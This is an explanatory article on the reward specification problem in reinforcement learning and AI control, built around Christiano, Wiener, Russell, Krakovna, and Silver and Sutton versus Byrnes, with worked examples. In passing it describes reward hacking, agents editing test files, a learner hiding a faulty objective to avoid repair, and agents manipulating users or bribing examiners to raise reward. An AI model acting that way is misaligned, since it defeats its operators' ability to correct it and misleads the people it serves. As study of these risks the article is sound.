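# The Specification Problem in Reinforcement Learning and Its Place in AI Control

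## Reinforcement learning, reward and the designer's intention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number assigned by a scoring rule called the reward function. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, robots that walk and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The method needs only a scoring rule, not a list of correct moves, so the designer has to find a rule under which the behaviour that scores best is also the behaviour they want. The specification problem is how to give a program a reward function and training environments that capture the intended goal. It is one part of AI control in the broad sense, which means getting a capable AI system to do what its operators intend while they remain able to correct it.

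### The basic vocabulary

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. For a household robot carrying a cup of tea to a table, the environment therefore includes the robot's own motors, arm and cameras as well as the floor and the table. Sutton and Barto also place the computation of the reward in the environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter. This is a harmless convention for a board game, but when a machine acts in the same world as the computer that calculates its reward, its inability to alter that calculation is an assumption that could turn out to be false.

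At each time step, the agent receives the state, which is a description of the situation (where the robot stands, how its joints bend, where the cup is), and picks an action, such as moving half a metre forward. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from a standard start to an end such as the cup standing on the table or lying broken on the floor. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

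Suppose the designer sets a reward of 1 for the step on which the cup comes to rest on the table and 0 for every other step. The return G adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a delivery on step 5 has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A delivery on step 10 has a return of about 0.39, and a dropped cup has a return of 0. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the goal of training is to raise the expected return J(π), the average of G over the episodes that policy π would produce. Regret is the best expected return that any policy could achieve minus J(π). If the best policy always delivers on step 5, a policy that does so half the time and otherwise drops the cup has an expected return and a regret of about 0.33 each. Both figures depend on the reward function, so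 a policy can have no regret under the function the designer wrote but a great deal under the one the designer should have written.

Even the discount factor changes what the agent learns. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It shows no improvement however long it trains. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping faster does not increase the return. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze fixes this by giving faster escapes a higher return.

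Their general advice is to reward the result and leave the means to learning, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. This advice rests on what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. The hypothesis includes no procedure for finding that number. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give a short proof that a suitable reward always exists in one sense. Let H be the set of all histories (records of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as its user wants. If H is not empty, a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history lies in H makes the wanted behaviour optimal. This is little help in practice, because the designer would have to recognise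 every member of H to use such a function, and the difficulty arises in the first place because nobody can write H down.

### How training makes rewarded behaviour more likely

In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters θ, often millions or billions of adjustable numbers, fix the probabilities of its actions. Policy-gradient methods adjust these numbers directly. The classical one, REINFORCE, goes as follows in Sutton and Barto's account. The robot runs an episode with its current parameters while the training program records each state, action and reward. For each action, the program computes the return that followed. It then finds the direction in which to shift the parameters so that the same action becomes more probable in the same state, and moves them that way by an amount proportional to the return:

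θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here α is the step size and the last term is the direction. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the action's current probability. Without that division, actions the agent already takes often would become even more likely simply because of their frequency. A common refinement subtracts a baseline from G, such as an estimate of the expected return from that state, so that an action with a worse result than expected becomes less likely.

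Suppose the robot must choose at the start between going round a rug and going across it, and at first picks each route half the time. The baseline is 0.5, the step size is 1, and the policy has one adjustable score per route. The robot goes round, delivers on step 5 and gets a return of 0.66. One update raises the probability of going round from 50% to about 54%. If the robot had gone across, snagged a wheel and delivered on step 10, the update would have lowered the probability of going across to about 47%. Training repeats this process over many episodes.

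The robot does not need to perceive its reward. Its network takes in camera images and joint angles, while the reward goes to the training program, which uses it to alter the network. Designers can choose to show the agent its reward too, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that received its past reward as an observation. Once training is over, the designer can switch off the scoring and the robot will go on carrying cups exactly as before. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that, after training, a system's output no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. So when a textbook describes the agent as maximising reward, the safe reading is that the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards higher reward. Only evidence can settle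 what the finished policy pursues, if it pursues anything.

In the Arbital article *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that reinforcement learning's key assumption is that the objective comes as numerical rewards the algorithm actually receives. The "environment" is whatever process computes those rewards, such as a board game or a human reviewer. On this view, training optimises the rewards received, which may differ from the rule the designer wrote down.

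### From the intended goal to behaviour in use

Several steps lie between what the designer wants and what the robot does in a stranger's house, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The intended goal is tea on the table, hot and unspilt, with no harm done on the way. It can be incomplete. Perhaps the designer has never considered whether the robot may push between two people who are talking.
2. The written reward function is "1 when the cup stands on the table". The failure here is misspecification: the rule gives its best score to something other than the intended behaviour. This one leaves out the vase beside the route, so the robot loses nothing by knocking it over. Behaviour that satisfies the letter of such a rule and misses its purpose goes by the name of specification gaming.
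3. The reward as computed comes from a pressure sensor in the tabletops of a few training rooms. The failure is faulty measurement, as when a book sets off the sensor. If the agent interferes with the sensor or the scoring program, the failure is reward tampering.
4. The learned policy is whatever training found that scores well in those rooms. Training may simply fail to produce a competent robot. It may also produce a competent one that has picked up the wrong regularity: if every training table was white, "take the cup to the table" and "take the cup to the white surface" earn the same reward.
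5. Behaviour in use takes place in a house with a brown table and a white washing machine. A robot that halts or flails has lost its skills out of distribution, that is, in situations that differ systematically from training. If it carries the cup smoothly to the washing machine, it has kept its skills and put them to another goal, and this is goal misgeneralisation.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but the system learns the wrong behaviour because of poor data or too weak a model. Between these, the paper places a case in which the designer could judge every outcome correctly, but doing so often is impractical. The cup robot's owner could inspect each delivery, but training may need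 many thousands of them, so a sensor checks them instead.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, describes a similar chain. It separates a requirement gap (the stated requirements differ from what the stakeholders intend), a model gap (the assumed environment differs from the real one) and an evaluation gap (the checks accept a program that violates the stated requirements). It also stresses that intentions change, because people often discover what they want only by using the product. On this account, reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, occurs when optimisation selects a program because a requirement gap or a model gap lets it score well.

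*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. For example, a reward function that ignores vases is fine in a house without any. Bad outcomes can also have causes other than the reward function, so the paper recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before they blame the objective.

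Ortega and colleagues (2018) distinguished three specifications, a coarser division that is widely used. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains them with a robot that must move a mug. The ideal specification is the intended goal, which is to move the mug in reasonable time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, here a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does in use.

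Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the intended goal and the trained objective, which is what training actually optimises. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the trained objective and the objective the trained system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues introduced both terms and reserved inner alignment for systems that internally search through options according to an objective of their own. Shah and colleagues drop that condition and apply the term to any difference between the design objective and the revealed one.

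Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective", meaning the goal that best explains a system's behaviour, to describe what the system pursues without looking inside it. For example, an agent might earn reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour in training fits "reach the door" and "reach something red" equally well, and only a maze with blue doors would distinguish them. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, to behave like a bottle cap, so the term is informative only for systems whose behaviour has some coherent direction.

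Authors disagree about how much "specification" covers. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm, so a designer who trains a delivery robot only with white tables has specified the task badly. Shah and colleagues include only the scoring function, so they would call the robot's failure with brown tables goal misgeneralisation under a correct specification. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, provided one says which part failed. The sensor scored every training delivery correctly, so rewriting the reward rule would change little, but adding a few brown tables to the training might change a lot.

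### Rewards for language models

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate good answers written by people. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) apply its terms to language models: the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model's probabilities over responses are the policy. Many methods treat each prompt and response as a one-step episode, but a coding agent's episode can run to hundreds of commands and file edits before the agent receives any score.

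Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback learns one. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better. A reward model, often a language model refitted to output a single number, then learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of a choice to the difference between the two scores r:

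P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The language model is then trained to maximize its score from the reward model minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the version trained to imitate human answers. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the language model may otherwise exploit the imperfect reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

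Leike and colleagues argued for learned rewards because such rewards separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Their argument depends on the assumption that people can often judge an outcome more easily than produce it. They concede that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer is no easier than finding it. Learning the reward can also introduce errors, because annotators may prefer the wrong response and the reward model may generalize their preferences incorrectly to responses unlike any they compared.

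In mathematics and programming, software can compute the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest form, a reward of 1 if the output matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. More generally, the reward can come from a fixed checker such as unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. This approach is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant one for building reasoning models and agents. The guide's example is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers rewarded correct answers and correct formatting and showed that such rules can teach elaborate step-by-step reasoning without human preference data.

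An automatic check avoids annotators' mistakes, but a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* also describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. That description is fair when the model can only output the answer to an arithmetic problem, but much less so when an agent can edit the test files.

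## Learning in an unknown environment and controlling a capable agent

A programmer who tests a new learning algorithm on a video game already has the game's score as a reward. The algorithm has to learn how the game works, and the programmer judges it by how high it learns to score. A company that wants an agent to run its warehouse would have to find a number that goes up only when the warehouse is run well, even if it could buy an agent that excels at raising any number. It would also need to notice if it had picked the wrong number, and be able to stop the agent.

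| | Reinforcement learning | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A reward that the agent receives | An agent that is good at pursuing goals |
| Missing piece | How the environment responds to the agent's actions | How to state the goal and get the agent to pursue it |
| Success | A return close to the best achievable | The intended outcome, with operators still able to correct the agent |
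| Effect of a more capable algorithm | High reward becomes easier to reach | Mistakes in the stated goal can matter more, because the agent finds more ways to exploit them |

### The steering problem

In *The steering problem* (2014), Paul Christiano isolates the second of these problems by assuming that research on ability has succeeded. Engineers have "black boxes", components they can use without knowing how they work, and each box matches a person, Hugh, at one well-defined task. One box assigns probabilities to statements and is never predictably worse at this than Hugh. Another learns from labelled examples as well as Hugh does, and a third earns as much reward as Hugh would in the same situation. The steering problem is to use such boxes to build a program that is as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted the user's project to succeed.

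Christiano defines "as useful" by comparing whole projects. The program is as useful as Hugh for a task if people can efficiently convert every project that would rely on Hugh for that task into one that relies on the program instead, without much more time, computation or human labour and without significant extra side effects. A program that scores well on some measure of Hugh's work would still fail this test if the project suffered.

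His example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. The organisers could try to write down everything that makes a conference good, but the list would be very long and probably incomplete. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than the people it imitates. Or they could have it maximise their satisfaction with the event, but a thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost, and a superficial one would produce a conference designed to do well on superficial measures.

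Christiano contrasts this with predicting, planning and reasoning, which are defined clearly enough that machines could already do them well with unlimited computing power. Nobody knows what to run on an unlimited computer to get a useful assistant. As a rough test, a difficulty concerns ability if unlimited computation would remove it, and probably concerns control if it would not.

Christiano's later essay *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* replaces the collection of boxes with a single reinforcement learner that acts over a series of episodes. The learner is competitive with a fixed policy X if, for every sequence of episodes, its total reward is almost as large as X would have earned. The shortfall is its regret, which Christiano measures against X rather than the best possible policy. Suppose X is the policy of a human organiser who would earn 0.8 per episode, or 800 over 1,000 episodes.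 If the learner earns 780, its regret is 20, much of which may come from early mistakes.

Low regret does not show whether anyone can build a safe and useful AI from such a learner, because the 780 points measure only what the organisers chose to reward. Christiano expects that a good learner could acquire resources and influence effectively, but he does not know how to build an equally effective one that would eventually use them as its owners would like.

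He chose this version because it assumes little. Any algorithm that does well in the real world across a range of environments could probably also do well at episodic reinforcement learning, so anyone who can build powerful AI of any kind can probably build such a learner. This version does make the problem easier by assuming that the learner maximises reward in each episode separately and never sacrifices one episode for later ones. Engineers can approximate this by resetting the learner between episodes.

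The steering problem assumes that developers have a capable system before they choose its goal. A reader's comment on the abridged version of *The Steering Problem* objects that Christiano's later proposals instead train a system from the ground up. The objection is fair, because a reinforcement learner acquires its skills by training on some reward, so a mistake in the reward can affect the skills it learns as well as the goal it pursues. Separating ability from goals helps to locate a difficulty, even though developers do not work in that order.

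Language models have also made goals easier to communicate than Christiano assumed. In 2014, the only machine ability he could name that would make the steering problem easy was exactly reproducing human behaviour. Training on human text produces a rough version of that ability, and a user can now ask for a well-run conference in ordinary English. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano reports that many AI researchers expected systems to learn human concepts from data, which people would then use to state goals. He called this hypothesis "very reasonable" but advised researchers not to count on it, because they knew little about what such methods would look like and could study existing ones much better.

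*The steering problem* also warns that an agent that works for reward may use its understanding of language only to predict what will earn reward. *The state of the steering problem* describes an AI that might know its operators are making a mistake and still not care. A model that correctly explains what the organisers meant has therefore shown that it understands them, but we need different evidence to tell whether it would act on that understanding when something else scored better.

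### A success for the algorithm and a failure for the designer

In a block-stacking task, a robot arm earned reward for the height of a red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, describe two ways to look at such behaviour. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they receive. When they use Atari games as a benchmark, they do not mind if the agent wins by a loophole, and a loophole may even be a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the specified objective. But for someone who wants the blocks stacked, the robot is useless. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task specification rather than to the learning algorithm.

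Designers cannot tell from the agent's score which kind of novelty has occurred. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, which proved pivotal. The flipped block was also a surprise, but a high bottom face was only part of what the robot's designers wanted, while winning at Go was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable from the undesirable.

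They also explain why better algorithms can make specification more important. Suppose the intended solution earns 10 points and an intricate loophole earns 12. A weak algorithm never finds the loophole, so it earns 10 points and does what the designer wanted. A stronger one finds it and earns 12. The stronger algorithm is better by the standard of reinforcement learning, but the designer's robot no longer works as intended, even though the reward hasn't changed. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point about video games in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*: a learner that discovers high-scoring glitches will exploit them and ignore the parts of the game its programmers care about.

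This is only a tendency. If the reward has no loophole worth exploiting, a stronger algorithm does the intended task better. A more capable model can also help with the specification, for example by interpreting a vague instruction more accurately.

### Wiener and Russell on choosing the purpose

This worry is older than modern reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, discussed checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He expected that militaries might use similar learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games because nobody could give it enough experience of real war. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points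 at the cost of national survival.

Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory keeps making bottles that nobody buys, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The goal is wrong and the correction comes too late, and Wiener gave the delay as much attention as the goal. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the muscles send back no information about their position. Similarly, an operator with a working off-switch may not realize until too late that it is time to use it.

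Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, quotes Wiener's best-known warning from the same article. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell complains that AI research has little to say about how to identify that purpose, because it studies how to achieve objectives and assumes they have already been supplied. He makes the same complaint about economics, statistics, control theory and operations research.

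This is accurate for the standard framework, since a proof that an algorithm has low regret takes the reward as given, but it is not true of all AI research. Russell himself helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and Leike and colleagues made learning the reward from user feedback the first half of their research programme.

The first half of Wiener's sentence concerns machines that people cannot effectively interfere with. When people can interfere, they can correct a wrong purpose, and the harm depends on how quickly they notice the mistake.

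### Why a good specification is only part of control

In 2017 Christiano divided the technical work on AI control into three areas. Reward learning aims to produce an objective close enough to what people want. Robustness means that the trained system should not do anything terrible in situations that were rare in training or absent from it. Deliberation, or amplification, means producing better judgements than an unaided person can, so that systems can still be trained on tasks that people cannot judge well. In his example of city planning, developers could train a system to produce plans that sound good to people. To train it to produce plans better than the ones people can recognise as good, they would have to build the cities and see what happened, or improve the judges, perhaps by giving each one many AI assistants to consult.

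None of the three areas is specifically about what happens after a mistake. Taylor and colleagues address this separately by dividing the problem into value specification, which means writing down the right objective, and error tolerance, which means designing systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective is somewhat wrong. *The steering problem* contains a similar category, "failing gracefully", for agents that do not resist correction when their goals are slightly off. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on training AI systems to have motives people can trust, lists accurate evaluation alongside other sub-problems, such as limits on the data developers can collect, AI systems that work against their tests, and the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions.

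Two thought experiments show how different these parts are. In the first, a perfect learner has a flawed reward. It knows how every action will turn out and always picks the one with the highest expected reward, so its regret is zero. The conference organisers reward it with the average mark on a feedback form. The learner will put together a good programme if that is the surest way to get high marks, but it will invite only generous markers if that is surer. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because this one already learns perfectly.

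The organisers would have to change the form, and they may meet resistance. Taylor and colleagues point out that a learner that knows its programmers want to repair a faulty objective has an incentive to hide the fault, since the repaired system would no longer pursue the current objective. This incentive applies to a learner that cares about what happens after the repair. Christiano's episodic learner, which considers only the current episode, would have much less reason to hide anything.

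Now imagine a perfect reward and an ordinary learner. Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* sets out when this would be enough. An AI makes T decisions one after another. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, measured in expected value, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on new data. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of

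ρ · k · √T

As the number of decisions grows, the total loss rises but the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. With ρ = 1 and k = 1, and ignoring a constant factor, the total loss is about 100 over 10,000 decisions (0.01 per decision) and about 1,000 over a million decisions (0.001 per decision).

In this argument, the loss from each decision is the value it gives up, assuming that every later decision will be a good one. These losses add up to the total loss. A perfect reward measures each of them exactly, so ordinary reinforcement learning reduces the total. When circumstances change, the system does badly until retraining corrects it, but no single mistake loses much value. Standard theory proves a bound on the total loss for convex problems, a mathematically simple class in which a learner cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Neural networks are not in that class, so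 for them Christiano offers plausibility arguments instead of a proof.

The same formula shows when a perfect reward is not enough. If one decision could destroy everything at stake, ρ is as large as the total value of the project and the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose the conference agent has only ever handled quiet events, and in its first fire it keeps the doors locked because that is how it has always prevented theft. The reward function correctly gives this a very low score, but only after people have died. A correct reward can teach the agent only about situations it has met, and some situations allow no second attempt. For this reason, Christiano roughly divides the alignment problem into the low-stakes case and the handling of catastrophes.

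In another version of this experiment, the agent generalises well but its operators cannot evaluate what it does, so they cannot know that the reward is perfect. An agent with a subtly wrong goal might pass every check they can carry out. They therefore have good reason to keep the power to correct it, even if they never turn out to need it. That power is hard to keep when the agents are fast, numerous or expert. *The steering problem* gives the examples of engineers overseeing the handling of individual Google searches, a million people overseeing a billion machines, and a physics undergraduate managing a team of world-class physicists. The difficulty remains even when the stakes are low. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

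Since these texts appeared, many researchers have begun using "AI control" in a narrower sense, for safeguards such as monitoring and restricted permissions that should prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned. These safeguards are one part of the broader problem that Russell and Christiano call AI control, which Russell defines as keeping systems of any level of intelligence strictly under human control. The term is used here in that broader sense.

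### Can user feedback keep the reward on target?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) offers a practical test of the distinction between the two problems. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years. They want rewards to come from the consequences of the agents' actions. If an expert judges a proposed cake recipe without tasting the cake, the agent can never discover a recipe better than the expert can recognise. A "grounded" reward, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it, does not have this limit.

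Silver and Sutton acknowledge that maximising a single signal from the world does not seem likely to produce a general assistant that does what its user wants. They suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment and output a single number. For the request "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return exam results. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust how the network chooses and combines the signals. They call this a bi-level optimisation, in which the upper level optimises user feedback and the lower level optimises the signals from the environment.

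Silver and Sutton's safety argument is that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent set to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change the reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise one another's goals when they see someone gaming the system, though they note that neither method guarantees perfect alignment. They also concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

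Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on this type of agent, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but he thinks the proposed rewards would fail. If the reward is a step count from a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the goal is a good Spanish exam result in five years, the agent can gain by accumulating money and using it to bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding user feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user.

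Byrnes then interprets the proposal's upper level as picking a reward from a large family of possible combinations, perhaps by setting weights on 100 different signals, though he is unsure because the proposal is brief. He argues that if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every combination, choosing cleverly among them does not help. He also argues that a sufficiently capable agent would foresee a programmer's wish to change its reward and plan around it, for instance by concealing what it was doing.

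Much of the disagreement is about the stakes, in Christiano's sense. Silver and Sutton describe a loop in which mistakes appear early and do little harm before someone fixes them. This is a reasonable expectation for a fitness app that can only send advice, because users would soon complain if the advice were bad. Byrnes describes an agent for which ρ is enormous and feedback may come too late or be under the agent's influence. The features that Silver and Sutton find most attractive make their agents more like the one Byrnes describes. An agent that pursues a goal for years, by methods its users do not understand, may show little sign of error until late, and more can go wrong in the meantime.

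Byrnes's argument is also weak in expecting a powerful agent's motives to match whatever behaviour would maximise its reward. Training may produce an agent that pursues something else, which could be better or worse. Byrnes considers whether such errors would cancel out but thinks it unlikely. His case against the proposal does not depend on the agent's motives matching its reward, however. Silver and Sutton offer the feedback loop as a way to correct misaligned rewards, but they do not explain how it would keep working once an agent could influence the feedback. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

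### Whether useful products force a solution

A company cannot easily sell an assistant that cheats its customers, so perhaps developers will have to solve specification to make money. Christiano's *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL* describes a common hope that people will learn to build useful AI before, or at the same time as, they learn to build dangerously powerful reinforcement learners. He thinks the hope is probably justified, though he would still prefer a better answer in advance. A commenter on Byrnes's essay goes further and suggests that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can reach extreme capabilities, in which case the tools for alignment would arrive along with the capabilities.

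Byrnes agrees that commercial pressure works for now. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result, and try again. When the commenter cited signs of dishonesty in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, Byrnes answered that the company would probably fix them soon without new ideas, because feedback against lying and cheating is as easy to give as feedback on mathematics. He expects this routine to yield impressive and profitable products for quite a while, then fail once agents can plan around it. He also fears that developers would train away the early warning signs and believe they had solved the problem.

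The commercial argument is strongest where customers can see the failure. If a delivery robot drops the cup, the buyer notices and the seller has a strong reason to fix it. But buyers who cannot tell a sound financial plan from a persuasive one will reward the persuasive one, and the market then has the same flaw as the feedback form at the conference. Market correction can also be slow, as with Wiener's factory owner, who learns that the goal was wrong when he goes bankrupt.

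Some failures do not hurt the buyer. *The steering problem* describes hypothetical autonomous companies that use human-level abilities to maximise growth. They might serve their owners well for years while paying people for protection and campaigning for favourable policies. Eventually they might become hard to remove, even if they no longer served anyone's interests.

Competition can also weaken operators' ability to correct the system, which is the other half of AI control. Human review takes time and money, and Christiano expects that as machines become cheaper and faster, operations without it will outcompete those with it, unless competitors agree to accept the expense and delay. A company that has made its agent dependable on ordinary tasks will find it easier to justify removing the reviewers, even though the agent's record on those tasks is weak evidence of how it would act in a situation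 it has never encountered.

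## How a written reward misses the intended goal

A designer usually learns that a reward function is faulty by watching an agent earn a high score for something nobody wanted. The classic cases come from video games and simulated robots, mostly from before 2020. The agents were simple by 2026 standards, but each task was small enough that we can trace why the unwanted behaviour scored well. The fault may lie in the rewards that guide the agent along the way, the description of the finished task, the simulator, or what a human judge can see of the result.

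### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race when it included the game in an internal set of racing benchmarks.

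The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen even if the designer also pays for finishing. Suppose the boat is in the lagoon, halfway round the course and 100 steps from the finish. The discount factor is 0.99, finishing earns 200 points, and the direct route passes no targets. The prize is 100 steps away, so its present value is 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73. If the boat circles instead, it earns 10 points at once and 10 more every 10 steps for ever:

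10 + 10 × 0.99¹⁰ + 10 × 0.99²⁰ + … = 10 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 105

Circling is therefore the best policy. It beats finishing even if the boat stops after the twelfth reward, at step 110. The designer could make finishing the better policy by raising the prize above about 286 points, but would have to know about the lagoon to calculate that figure. A more patient agent would need a much larger prize. With a discount factor of 0.999, finishing is worth about 181 and circling about 1,000.

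### Guiding the agent without changing the goal

Designers have a good reason to reward things other than the final result. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward that matches the true measure of success is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which makes it hard for agents to learn from. Experts therefore replace sparse rewards with more frequent ones, which they typically design by trial and error. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping.

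In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They kept the reward of 1 for the finished stack and added 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, plus smaller rewards that grew as the arm or the brick got closer to its target. With all of these, the arm learned the task. But Popov and colleagues warn that adding such rewards, known as shaping, typically changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

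In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

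Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem says that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. The proof is short if we add up the discounted bonuses along a path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, the total is

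γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore shifts the value of every policy from that state by the same amount and cannot change their order. When an episode can end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero so that the sum is still −Φ(s₀).

Suppose the boat's designer replaces the points for targets with a bonus based on a potential, Φ, which is the percentage of the course behind the boat. Φ is 50 in the lagoon and falls to 0 once the race is over. If the boat moves from 50 to 60 in one step, it receives 0.99 × 60 − 50 = 9.4. If it then returns to 50, it receives 0.99 × 50 − 60 = −10.5, so the round trip loses about 1 point. Circling forever is worth −50 in total, while finishing is worth 73 − 50 = 23. The difference is 73 points in favor of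 finishing, the same as it would be without the bonus.

The theorem preserves the best policy under whatever reward the designer starts with, even a bad one. If the points for targets stay in place and the designer adds the potential on top, circling is worth 105 − 50 = 55 and still beats finishing, which is worth 23. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in the real case as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which implies a correct reward underneath. But in OpenAI's account the target score was the whole reward, so a potential-based bonus could not have made finishing the best policy, and someone would have had to replace the score.

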